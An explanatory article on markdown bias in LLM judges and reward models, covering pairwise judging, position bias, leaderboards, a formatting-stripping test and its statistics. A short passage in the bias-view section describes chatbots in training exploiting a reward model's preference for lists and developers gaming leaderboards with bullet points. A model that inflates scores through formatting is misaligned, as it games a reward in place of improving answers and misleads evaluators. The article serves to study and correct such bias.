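# Markdown bias in LLM judges: testing win rates by stripping the formatting

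## LLM judges, win rates and markdown

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that compares answers from other models and picks the better one. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots and to choose between versions of a model during training, mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. Many LLM judges favour answers with headings, bullet points and bold text. Chatbots produce this formatting with markdown, a small set of plain-text symbols that a chat window displays as formatted text. A judge has a format bias if it prefers one answer to another with the same content because of the formatting. Researchers look for this bias with a stripping test, in which they remove the markdown from the answers, run the judge again and compare the two sets of verdicts.

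The test is easy to run, but people disagree about what its result means. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a judge reaches a verdict and how verdicts are combined into a score.

### From prompt to verdict

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised the usual procedure, which they call pairwise comparison, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Two models answer the same prompt, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. A script then assembles a longer prompt for a third model, the judge. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write this input as (I, Q, R₁, R₂), where I is the instruction to the judge, Q is the user's question, and R₁ and R₂ are the two responses.

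The default template of Zheng and colleagues instructs the judge to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The instruction does not mention formatting. The question comes next, followed by the two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", with lines marking the start and end of each. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. The script extracts the code and discards or stores the rest.

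There are variants. A judge can mark a single answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a rival. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, an open-source library that runs several judge-based benchmarks through one interface, ask for a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers and convert the difference into a probability:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of A − score of B)))

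Equal scores give A 50%. Scores of 8 and 6 give it about 65%, so a two-point gap counts as a moderate preference rather than a full win.

One verdict is weak evidence of a model's quality, so evaluators repeat the comparison over hundreds of prompts and compute a win rate, which is the share of comparisons the model wins, with a tie counted as half a win. Suppose model X is compared with model Y on 500 prompts and wins 300, ties 40 and loses 160. Its win rate is (300 + 20) / 500, or 64%, and Y's is 36%. A model compared with its own answers should have a win rate of 50%. Changing the opponent, the set of prompts or the judge can change a model's win rate.

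### Why each pair goes to the judge twice

Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 chose it as the more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer, again as the more detailed.

This is position bias, a preference for an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure how common it was, the same researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of their opening questions twice, producing pairs of very similar quality. They then showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in another 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 23.8% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75%.

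The remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, A-B and B-A. Zheng and colleagues then award a win only to an answer that wins both times, and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. Other evaluators keep both verdicts and count them equally. Under either rule, a judge that always picked the first answer would give every model a win rate of exactly 50%. Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many judgements. The bias evens out over many prompts, though position may still affect any single verdict.

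Later judges may need this precaution less. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found a position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the judge always picks the first answer. Soumik calls that negligible. But the test used pairs of identical answers, which makes it easy to pass, because the judges of 2023 also declared ties between identical answers and then flipped on answers that were merely similar. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu in which eight of nine judges ended up always choosing A on pairwise tasks. The second run still seems worthwhile, especially in research on formatting, because if the formatted answer always came first, nobody could tell whether the judge preferred markdown or just the first answer.

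### What a person sees and what a judge reads

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop bread going stale. The chatbot might send back this text:

```
### Keeping bread fresh

- **Keep it at room temperature.** Bread goes stale faster in a fridge.
- **Freeze what you won't eat within two days.** Slice it first, then toast it from frozen.
```

The same advice as plain prose:

```
Keep bread at room temperature, because it goes stale faster in a fridge. Freeze what you won't eat within two days. Slice it first, then toast it from frozen.
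```

In the markdown version, the hash signs mark a heading, the hyphens mark list items and the double asterisks mark bold text. A chat window normally renders these symbols, so the user sees a line in larger type, two bullets and some bold words instead. The plain version looks the same before and after rendering.

A text judge receives the raw characters of an answer instead of a rendered page. When the script pastes an answer into the template described above, the judge receives three hash signs where the user sees a larger line. People like bullet points partly because they make it easy to skim for a particular item, but that reason does not automatically apply to a judge that processes raw symbols. A judge that favours the first version of the bread answer may instead be responding to the structure that the symbols express, or to an association between such symbols and good answers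 that it learned in training.

### Which leaderboards use LLM judges

Four public benchmarks supply most of the prompts and scores in this field. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, from creative writing to mathematics, on which an LLM judge compares models or, often, marks each answer out of ten. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own, according to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues selected from 200,000 real user prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). An LLM judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's, in both orders, on a five-point scale. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge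 Anchor Selection* (2026). Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public write their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote.

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rely on model judges, while Chatbot Arena relies on people. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose pairwise votes because a large crowd of people cannot share one grading rubric, but each person can say which of two answers they prefer. Voters can also choose "tie" or "both are bad", and they see the models' names only after voting. The site, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, has collected more than 82 million votes, according to its operators.

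Chatbot Arena's public ranking comes from human votes, as both Arena's *FAQ* and an outside study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), confirm, but some papers get this wrong. Soumik lists Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as a benchmark that relies on LLM judges. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), describes the public's votes correctly, but its entry on MT-Bench says a crowdsourced battle platform uses "judges like GPT-4". The mistake is easy to make because Zheng and colleagues presented MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and the LLM judge in a single paper. They also had LLM judges re-evaluate 3,000 of the site's comparisons to see how often models and voters agreed. Other researchers have since had LLM judges evaluate the site's published conversations, as in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models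 without Ground Truth* (2026). These are experiments on Arena's data, separate from its public ranking.

The difference matters because researchers use Arena as the human standard for judge-based benchmarks. Dubois and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.94 between the original AlpacaEval and Arena, where 1 would mean the same order of models. If LLM judges also produced Arena's ranking, that figure would only show that LLM judges agree with each other. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that all the automatic benchmarks it examined correlated less with Arena than they had at release, and that AlpacaEval's correlation was among those that had fallen most.

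On single verdicts, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons in which neither side called a tie, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties and flipped verdicts included, the two figures drop to 66% and 63%, where chance would give 33%. Agreement rose from about 70% when two models were closely matched to almost 100% when one was far ahead. Current leaderboards contain many close matches. When Lushtaku and colleagues compared recent judges with human votes on 20 frequently tested Arena models, the general-purpose judges reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.11 to 0.17. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to noise in the human votes. Something as slight as bold type is presumably most likely to change a verdict when the contest is close.

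### Preference data, reward models and ratings

Verdicts on pairs of answers are used to train models as well as to rank them. Preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which is better. The labels may come from people, as in the votes that Arena publishes, or from a model, as in UltraFeedback, a dataset that Chiang and colleagues describe as a synthetic approximation of human preferences.

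Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which is typically an LLM with its text output replaced by a single score (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). They train it to score the preferred answer above the other one. They then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also have an LLM judge supply the reward directly, a practice Ye and colleagues mention. If the people or models that labeled the data preferred answers with bullet points, the chatbot may learn to use more of them.

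For rankings, the pairwise results have to become one number per model. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor a rating r and assumes that only the difference between two ratings determines who is likely to win:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_Y − r_X))

A computer then finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded wins and losses. Equal ratings mean an even chance, and a gap of about 0.58 means the higher-rated model wins 64% of the time. Because gaps add up, the ratings also predict results for pairs that were never compared. If X beats Y 64% of the time and Y beats Z 64% of the time, X should beat Z about 76% of the time.

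Arena computes its ratings this way, and Li and colleagues do the same for Arena-Hard. The method resembles the Elo rating system in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Evaluators can also add terms to the equation. Arena does this for style control, which adjusts its ratings for length and formatting.

A model can win 64% of comparisons without being better than its opponent. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when Dubois and colleagues told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and the benchmark now has a version that corrects for length. Headings and bold text might give a model a similar advantage, so a model that wins 64% of the time might lose some of its lead if both models wrote plain text.

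## How the stripping test is run

An evaluator who has a set of answers and verdicts can run a stripping test in six steps:

1. Save the answers, the verdict on each prompt, the judge prompt and the exact version of the judge.
2. Decide what to do with code, tables and mathematics, where the same symbols can carry meaning.
3. Remove heading marks, bullets, bold and emoji by fixed rules.
4. Check that every stripped answer has the same words in the same order as the original.
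5. Judge the stripped answers with the same judge, the same prompt and both orders.
6. Compare the old and new verdicts prompt by prompt.

### Removing the formatting

A few rules cover most answers:

- Headings: delete the hash signs and leave the words on a line of their own.
- Bullets: delete the hyphen, asterisk or plus sign at the start of the line and keep the line break.
- Numbered lists: keep the numbers, since a later sentence may refer to "step 3".
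- Bold and italics: delete the asterisks or underscores around the words.
- Emoji: delete them, unless the user asked for them.
- Code and mathematics: leave them exactly as they are.

Emoji are ordinary characters, not markdown, but chatbots use them as decoration in much the same way, so evaluators usually treat them as formatting.

Here is an answer about a full hard disk, before stripping:

```
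### Checking disk space 💾

- **See how much is free.** Run `df -h`.
- **Find the largest folders.** Run:

~~~
# sizes of the folders here
du -h --max-depth=1
~~~
```

And after:

```
Checking disk space

See how much is free. Run `df -h`.
Find the largest folders. Run:

~~~
# sizes of the folders here
du -h --max-depth=1
~~~
```

A script that deletes every hash sign at the start of a line can break code, where the hash sign may mark a comment that the computer ignores. If the script stripped the hash sign from "# sizes of the folders here", the computer would try to run those words as a command, and a judge could fairly mark the answer down for broken code. Formulas have the same problem, because an asterisk can mean multiplication and an underscore can mark a subscript. The safest script sets the code and formulas aside, strips the rest of the text, and then puts them back.

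Tables are harder to strip because once the script deletes the vertical bars, nothing shows which column a word belongs to. The evaluator can leave tables alone, but then the "plain" answers keep some formatting. Turning each row into a line of labelled values adds words, and dropping every prompt with a table in either answer may remove the prompts on which formatting matters most. No option is clearly right, but the evaluator should at least choose one before seeing the new verdicts, apply it to both models and report how many answers it affected.

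Stripping by rule differs from rewriting, which can also change the wording. The plain version of the bread answer in the previous section was a rewrite, since it dropped the heading and merged two sentences. Researchers often rewrite because the result reads more naturally. For the reward-model benchmark *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to remove the markdown from answers without changing the content. The average correct answer to their safety questions shrank from 385 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to 172, and deleting symbols seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

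The check in step 4 would catch a change of that size. A script reduces each version to a list of its words and numbers, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and flags any answer whose two lists differ. The disk-space answer passes, but a rewritten answer almost never would, so an evaluator who rewrites answers needs another way to show that the rewrite kept the content.

### Judging the stripped answers

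The second round of judging should differ from the first only in the answers. This can be difficult because companies update the models behind their public names. Soumik called GPT-4o by a general name instead of a fixed version, and warns that such names can refer to different versions over time. If an evaluator takes last year's verdicts from a leaderboard and judges only the stripped answers today, any difference may come from a change in the judge. Judging the original answers again in the same week avoids this.

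The judge prompt has to stay the same too. Soumik found that asking judges to reason step by step weakened the preference for markdown in some of them. The prompt can also affect the number of ties. Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 judge 400 pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. A minimal prompt produced ties on 32.8% of the pairs, while a prompt that asked for reasoning and for scores on five criteria produced ties on 12.5%. If an evaluator improved the prompt between the two rounds, the win rate could change for reasons unrelated to markdown.

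Even with everything fixed, some verdicts will change by chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the rate at which a GPT-4o-mini judge's verdicts flipped ranged from 0% on several questions to 46% on one about coding. If the verdict on a question like the coding one changes after an evaluator strips the markdown from an answer, it may have changed by chance alone.

Judging the original answers a second time and counting the changed verdicts gives a baseline for noise. Prompts where neither answer contained markdown provide a baseline without the extra run, because stripping leaves the text unchanged and any new verdict is noise. These prompts tend to be simpler, though, so the noise on the rest may be higher.

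### Comparing two models, or an answer with itself

An evaluator can use the stripped answers in two tests. In a two-model test, the evaluator strips the formatting from both models' answers and has the judge compare them again. In a same-answer test, the evaluator pairs each answer with its own stripped version and asks the judge which is better.

In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues ran an early same-answer test. They collected seven small open models' answers to Chatbot Arena prompts and picked out those with a particular feature, such as bold text, a list or an emoji. They removed only that feature and gave the judge both versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of pairs and the unbolded one in 1%, and called the other 19% ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the bold version's win rate was 89.5%.

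The formatted and stripped versions have the same content, so a judge indifferent to formatting would pick each one half the time. Nobody has to decide which answer is better, as they would when comparing answers from two models. Removing one formatting feature at a time also shows which features matter, while stripping them all at once shows only their combined effect.

Soumik reports a same-answer comparison on a different scale, the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose markdown. To convert a score to a win rate, add 1 and divide by 2, so a score of 0.5 becomes 75%. Soumik had 50 pairs and originally put the markdown version first in every one. A later revision added a copy of each pair with the order reversed, so that a preference for the first answer would cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote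 both versions of these answers, so Soumik compared two ways of writing the same content and did not strip anything.

The same-answer test measures the judge's preference for markdown, while the two-model test measures how much a difference in formatting affects a particular comparison. That effect depends on the judge's preference, how much markdown each model uses, and how close the comparison is. For example, even a strong preference for bullet points won't help either model if neither uses them.

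The effect of stripping depends on how evenly matched the two models are, because formatting mostly changes verdicts that were already close. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* altered the input to judges in a range of bias tests and found that each extra 0.1 in the judge's original margin halved the odds that the verdict would flip. The Bradley–Terry model predicts something similar for win rates. Suppose formatting adds 0.4 to a model's rating. Against an equal opponent, its win rate rises from 50% to about 60%. Against an opponent it already beats 90% of the time, its win rate rises only to about 93%. The same markdown bias can therefore produce a drop of ten points in one two-model test and three in another.

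A stripping test can also score single pieces of writing instead of comparing pairs. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that a judge gave models lower scores when they were told to write in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. To check whether the judge was penalizing the markup itself, they stripped the LaTeX and had the judge score the bare prose as well. A much higher score for the prose would have meant the judge was at fault. They report that the scores did not meaningfully change and conclude that the writing itself was worse. This is broadly right, but the result varied by model. After stripping, the loss grew from 6.8 points to 7.8 for Qwen3-32B but shrank from 13.7 to 10.1 for Qwen3-8B, so the markup may explain about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's loss.

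### A worked example

In this invented example, models A and B answer 400 prompts, and a judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. For simplicity, there are no ties and the two orders always agree. A wins 256 prompts, or 64%. The evaluator then strips the formatting from both models' answers and runs the judge again, and A wins 216, or 54%.

The drop is ten points, or 40 prompts, but more than 40 verdicts changed:

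| | A wins after stripping | B wins after stripping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A won before | 196 | 60 | 256 |
| B won before | 20 | 124 | 144 |
| Total | 216 | 184 | 400 |

The verdict changed from A to B on 60 prompts and from B to A on 20. The other 320 verdicts stayed the same.

Could this be noise? If the judge were merely inconsistent, changes in the two directions would be about equally common, and the 80 changes would split roughly 40–40. McNemar's test checks whether the actual split is too lopsided to be chance. It ignores the verdicts that stayed the same and uses only the two counts of changes, here b = 60 and c = 20:

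χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (40 − 1)² / 80 = 39² / 80 ≈ 19.0

The 1 in the formula is a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more cautious because counts can only be whole numbers. By chance, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a result of 19.0 or higher would occur about once in 75,000 tries, so stripping almost certainly affected the verdicts.

Soumik uses the same test to check whether better judge prompts bring verdicts closer to human ones. With one new prompt, 69 of Claude Sonnet 4's 400 verdicts went from wrong to right and 23 went from right to wrong, which gives 45² / 92, or about 22.0. With GPT-4o as the judge, another change corrected 39 verdicts and made 30 correct ones wrong, which gives 8² / 69, or about 0.9. A difference that small could easily be chance.

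McNemar's test shows that there is an effect but not how large it is. For the size, the evaluator needs an interval around the ten-point drop. The standard error of a paired difference, with n prompts, is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(80 − 1,600 / 400) / 400 = √76 / 400 ≈ 0.022

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives about 0.043, so the 95% interval for the drop is 10 ± 4.3 points, or roughly 6 to 14. The true drop could be fairly modest or large enough to erase A's lead.

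Real data will contain ties, which McNemar's test doesn't handle. The evaluator can instead score each prompt before and after stripping, with 1 for a win by A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then subtract the second score from the first and average the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With no ties, this gives the same interval as the formula above.

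#### Why pairing by prompt helps

If the evaluator had kept only the two win rates, 64% and 54%, and treated them as results from two separate sets of 400 prompts, the interval would be 10 ± 6.8 points. It is wider because the calculation has to allow for the chance that one set of prompts suits model A better than the other set does. If A is good at code and B is good at poetry, a few extra coding prompts in the first set would raise A's win rate even if markdown had no effect.

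When both rounds use the same prompts, a coding prompt that favours A does so before and after stripping, so its effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one verdict from the other. *Context Over Content* (2026) makes the same point about a different experiment, in which each item "serves as its own control" because judges evaluated it with and without a mention of what their verdicts would lead to.

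In the example, 320 of the 400 verdicts did not change, and those prompts add nothing to the difference. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 1,000 prompts in each round instead of 400 to get an interval of ± 4.3 points. Pairing takes no extra work if the original verdict for each prompt was kept, but a published leaderboard score does not include those verdicts.

#### Small effects and many comparisons

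A test with 400 prompts can miss a small effect. Soumik estimates that, with 400 pairs and 40 to 50 changed verdicts, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 4 to 5 points. Noisy judges change more verdicts, which makes small effects harder to detect. With 80 changed verdicts, as in the example, the same calculation gives about 6 points. A 3-point drop that isn't significant under McNemar's test might therefore be real, so the evaluator should report the interval instead of concluding that formatting had no effect.

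Running many tests and picking out the striking results risks mistaking chance for a real effect. A leaderboard with 20 models has 190 pairs, so even if formatting made no difference, about 9 or 10 pairs would show a significant result at the 5% level. Soumik made 20 comparisons and therefore used a stricter threshold. One result, with 45 verdicts corrected and 27 spoiled, would have been significant as a single test (p = 0.045) but did not meet the stricter threshold.

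### Stripping one side at a time

The two-model test shows that A lost ten points when both models lost their markdown. It does not show how much the markdown was worth to each of them. To find out, the evaluator can also strip one side and leave the other formatted. Together with the two results above, this makes a four-cell design. The numbers are A's win rates, again invented:

| | B formatted | B stripped |
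|---|---|---|
| A formatted | 64% | 72% |
| A stripped | 43% | 54% |

With both models formatted, A wins 64%. If the evaluator strips the markdown from A only, A's win rate falls 21 points to 43%. Stripping B as well raises it 11 points to 54%. If the evaluator strips B first, A's win rate rises 8 points to 72%, then falls 18 points to 54% when A is stripped too. The net drop is 10 points in either order.

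A's markdown raised its win rate by 18 to 21 points, and B's raised its own by 8 to 11. Averaging the two routes gives 19.5 and 9.5. The routes differ partly because a given change in strength moves win rates most near 50%, and the fall from 64% to 43% crosses that range. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the two estimates of the effect for A are closer together, at about 0.86 and 0.78.

The one-sided cells show that formatting alone can turn a clear win for A into a loss, a stronger bias than the ten-point drop might suggest. Zhang and colleagues give an example of such a reversal, using a prompt that asked for the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but it preferred A after the researchers put parts of A in bold. Both answers gave the length as 148.51 metres. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often such reversals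 happen.

RM-Bench is the published work most similar to the four-cell design. For each question, Liu and colleagues produced a correct and an incorrect answer, each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. They compared every style of the correct answer with every style of the incorrect one, for nine comparisons per question. Because they knew which answer was correct, they could report a reward model's accuracy, whereas an ordinary two-model test gives only a win rate.

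The nine comparisons fall into three groups: "easy" ones, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" ones, where the styles match, and "hard" ones, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that relies on length or markdown does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

The hard score is a poor measure of format bias on its own, however, because two of its three comparisons set a concise answer against a detailed one, so length changes too. Only the third, which sets a detailed plain answer against a detailed answer with markdown, isolates the formatting. *SteerRM* (2026), which presents a method for reducing format bias in reward models, describes the hard comparisons as plain correct answers against formatted incorrect ones, without mentioning length. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026)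 keeps the correct answer concise and varies only the incorrect one, and accuracy generally falls when the incorrect answer becomes detailed or gains markdown. The effect of markdown in that test is only the difference in accuracy between the detailed plain and detailed markdown versions of the incorrect answer. An evaluator who wants to study markdown alone should use the four RM-Bench comparisons that involve only the two detailed styles.

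*SteerRM* treats comparisons with matching styles as fair with respect to format. That is reasonable in RM-Bench, where the same model usually wrote both answers in the same style. But in a contest between two models, each writing in its usual style, one may use a heading for every paragraph and the other a single bullet list. So in the invented example, only the 54% cell compares answers with equal formatting.

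With 400 prompts and both orders, each cell takes 800 judgements, so the four cells of the full design take 3,200, compared with 1,600 for the two-model test. An evaluator who cannot run that many could run the one-sided cells on a random subset of the prompts, though the intervals would be wider.

The extra cells are most useful when the two-model test shows no change in win rates. Suppose models C and D use markdown in much the same way and each wins 50% of the time. After the evaluator strips both, each still wins 50%. But C wins 66% when only D is stripped and 34% when only C is stripped. The judge has a strong format bias worth 16 points to each model, but the two advantages cancel out. An evaluator who ran only the two-model test might wrongly conclude that the judge had no markdown bias.

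## Three views of what a lower win rate means

In the worked example above, stripping the formatting cut model A's win rate from 64% to 54%. The drop was almost certainly not due to chance, but the statistics can't show whether A deserved those ten points.

Suppose model A's win rate falls when the formatting is stripped. On the bias view, A did not earn its extra wins, because the judge was rewarding decoration. On the presentation view, A earned at least some of them, because clear layout is part of a good answer. On the more sceptical overlap view, presentation and substance overlap too much in the available data for anyone to tell, and evaluators should publish win rates both with and without formatting.

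### The bias view

One view is that an answer and its stripped copy are equally good because they contain the same facts, reasoning and mistakes, so any consistent preference between them counts as bias. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect an unbiased judge to score close to 50% on such pairs. Soumik pairs markdown and prose versions of the same content and treats "tie" as the correct verdict on every pair.

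The argument assumes that only content can make one answer better than another, and anyone who thinks layout helps readers will reject that. Zhang and colleagues also argue, without relying on this assumption, that formatting is easier to change than quality. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 to an answer's score for a bulleted list and the same amount for correcting a factual error. A chatbot in training can put a list in every answer, but it can correct only the errors it knows how to fix. In popular training methods, the reward model scores the chatbot's new answers over many rounds, so even a mild preference for lists can produce a chatbot that uses them everywhere. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a preference for formatting can cause trouble in training even if people share it.

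If a leaderboard's judge rewards bullet points, a developer could climb the ranking by adding them. Soumik points out that models trained on text with little markdown would be at a disadvantage.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, instead call a judge's bias explicit if it comes from the judge's instructions and implicit if it does not. They accept that every judge needs some bias, since choosing between two answers requires giving some qualities more weight than others. They aim to make as many of these biases as possible explicit, so that others can see and criticise them. The default judge prompt of Zheng and colleagues does not mention formatting, so a preference for bold text would be implicit, unless one thinks the word "helpfulness" covers it.

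Feuer and colleagues count style, by which they mean tone as well as layout, as part of helpfulness. But they argue that judges give it too much weight, for instance by penalising sarcasm far more heavily than factual errors. They suggest this happens because a benchmark such as Arena-Hard asks a small number of questions about a very wide range of subjects, and if a judge applies the same criteria to all of them, those criteria will tend to be stylistic. A judge can look for tidy headings in any answer, but checking facts about tax law takes different knowledge from checking facts about Python.

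The three views lead to different remedies. Soumik recommends that evaluators normalise the formatting before judging or tell the judge to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues want developers to separate format from content in training as well as in evaluation. Feuer and colleagues would rely less on general preferences and more on benchmarks with known correct answers. On the bias view, 54% is the fairer figure for model A, but Feuer and colleagues would presumably also want to know how many of A's answers were right.

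### The presentation view

Headings can help a reader find one fact in a long answer. Stripping them leaves the same words but makes the answer less useful. A judge is then right to prefer the formatted version, and the lower win rate after stripping reflects a real loss to the reader.

On human preference, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang write in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it." Nathan Lambert makes a longer case for style in his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on preference data. Early critics dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer", meaning that it changed little besides how answers looked. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert replies that people value style for its own sake, which is why a retelling of familiar material, such as *Sapiens*, can become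 a bestseller. He also argues that style is closely tied to the information itself.

Lambert's main example is a pair of answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" Both come from versions of Tülu 3, an open model, one before training on preference data and one after. The earlier version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The later one wrote a short definition, a numbered list with bold labels, and separate parts on applications and challenges. In *Lecture 9*, he describes restructured answers like this as easier to read and use, with no loss of content.

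The example is weaker evidence of a preference for formatting than it looks, because the later answer is also longer and covers methods and risks that the earlier one leaves out. A reader might prefer it for those reasons alone. Stripping the formatting would show how much of the preference came from it.

Lambert is also writing about what people value, and an LLM judge does not skim a page as people do. Defending the judge therefore requires also assuming that it stands in for a human reader and favours headings when a reader would.

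Neither Lambert nor the Arena team opposes correcting for style. In the article introducing Arena's style control, Li and colleagues imagine one model that gives accurate but terse answers and another that is less reliable but writes long answers with excellent markdown. They say the question of which is better has more than one dimension, and they want to measure style and substance separately.

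Lambert thinks developers have often overdone "chattiness", his term for longer answers, heavy markdown, emoji and bullet points. He says that many models gained far more on automatic chat benchmarks than on Arena. He approves of length corrections because they give shorter, useful answers a chance to win. He judges the extra material by whether it helps anyone, and cites Starling Beta, a small model that rose ten places on Arena after RLHF, as a case where longer answers did help the people rating them.

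On the presentation view, the 54% in the worked example comes from comparing two sets of damaged answers. A lost more than B, perhaps because A had used formatting better.

### The overlap view

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found in *What Wins a Vote?* that heavily formatted answers tended to win votes on Compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to Chatbot Arena. They give two explanations. Voters may be responding to the formatting itself, in which case style control removes a bias. Alternatively, stronger models may organise their answers more clearly as part of answering better, so controlling for style would remove some of the evidence that they are stronger.

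Vote records cannot distinguish these explanations. Suppose the answer with more headings wins 600 of 1,000 votes. Voters may like headings, and would have split evenly without them. Or the models that use more headings may also get more facts right, and would have won 600 votes in plain text too. Adding a term for headings to a Bradley–Terry regression would lower the ratings of models that use many headings in both cases, because the regression doesn't include a measure of accuracy. Comparing different answers from the same model helps a little, but a model may also use more headings on the questions it understands best.

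The features also overlap. Long answers usually contain more bold text and lists, so the estimated effect of each feature depends on what else is in the regression. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating any of these estimates as the effect of adding one feature to an otherwise unchanged answer.

Their own solution is an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed. A same-answer test does this with an LLM judge instead of voters. The overlap view is therefore a stronger objection to style control than to stripping. But a stripping test shows only that formatting changed the verdict. People can still disagree about whether it should have.

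For leaderboards, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings together. Comparing the two shows how much a model's position depends on presentation, without treating either ranking as the true one. They also want operators to say what an adjustment removes and to describe the adjustment as a choice. In July 2026, Compar:IA's live leaderboard already came close to this. It applied style control by default and let visitors switch it off.

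An evaluator who followed this advice would report both 64% and 54% for model A and note what the script had stripped. That is honest, but if A leads before stripping and B leads after it, someone who has to choose one model still cannot tell from the rankings which to use.

### Five questions that divide the views

A person can take different views of different kinds of formatting. For example, bold type could be decoration while numbered steps are a real help. The three views still lead to different expectations on five questions, which the next five sections cover in order.

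#### How large is the preference when the content is fixed?

If the bias view is right, judges should prefer the formatted version of the same answer well over half the time, even where formatting has little use, as in a short story. Under the presentation view, the preference should depend on how useful the formatting is, so it should be strong for technical instructions and weak for fiction. A high average win rate is compatible with both views, so the differences between kinds of prompt are more informative. Soumik, who calls the preference a bias, concedes in an appendix that on technical questions judges "may be tracking a real readability advantage".

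On the overlap view, formatted answers have an advantage in ordinary comparisons partly because their content is better, so the advantage should shrink when the content is held constant.

#### Does stripping damage the content?

A same-answer test keeps the content fixed only if the markdown carried none of it. On the bias view, a person should be able to learn and do the same things with the stripped answer as with the original. On the presentation view, some of the structure is content. Consider this list:

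```
- Pack in your hand luggage:
  - medicines
  - nothing sharp, including:
    - scissors
    - penknives
  - passport
```

If a script deletes the indentation along with the hyphens, "passport" appears to be one of the sharp objects to leave out. The words and their order are unchanged, so the check in step 4 of the procedure would not catch the problem. On the overlap view, such cases should be common enough that no single rule separates format from content in every answer.

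#### Do human readers share the preference?

Judges stand in for people, so if the presentation view is right, people should favour formatting about as much as judges do. On the bias view, judges should favour it more than people do, or favour features that people don't care about.

People can be biased too, so their agreement with LLM judges would not settle whether favoring markdown is a bias. Lambert notes that long answers can seem more thorough and trustworthy to users who assess them quickly, and headings might have the same effect. A better test would measure whether formatting helps people understand or use an answer, as well as whether they vote for the formatted version.

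Zilinskas and colleagues propose a more specific experiment: adding or removing bold text and headings at random. They suspect that this formatting matters most when voters have little else to judge by. If so, changing it should alter more votes after one exchange with the models than after several.

#### Did judges learn it from skewed labels?

On the bias view, the people and models that labelled preference data gave formatting more credit than it deserved, and later models learned to do the same. Correcting the labels should weaken the preference without making a reward model worse at recognising good answers. On the presentation view, labellers favoured formatted answers because those answers were better, so removing the preference should make the reward model somewhat less accurate. On the overlap view, counting how often formatted answers win in the data cannot show which explanation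 is right, because those answers may also have been longer or more complete.

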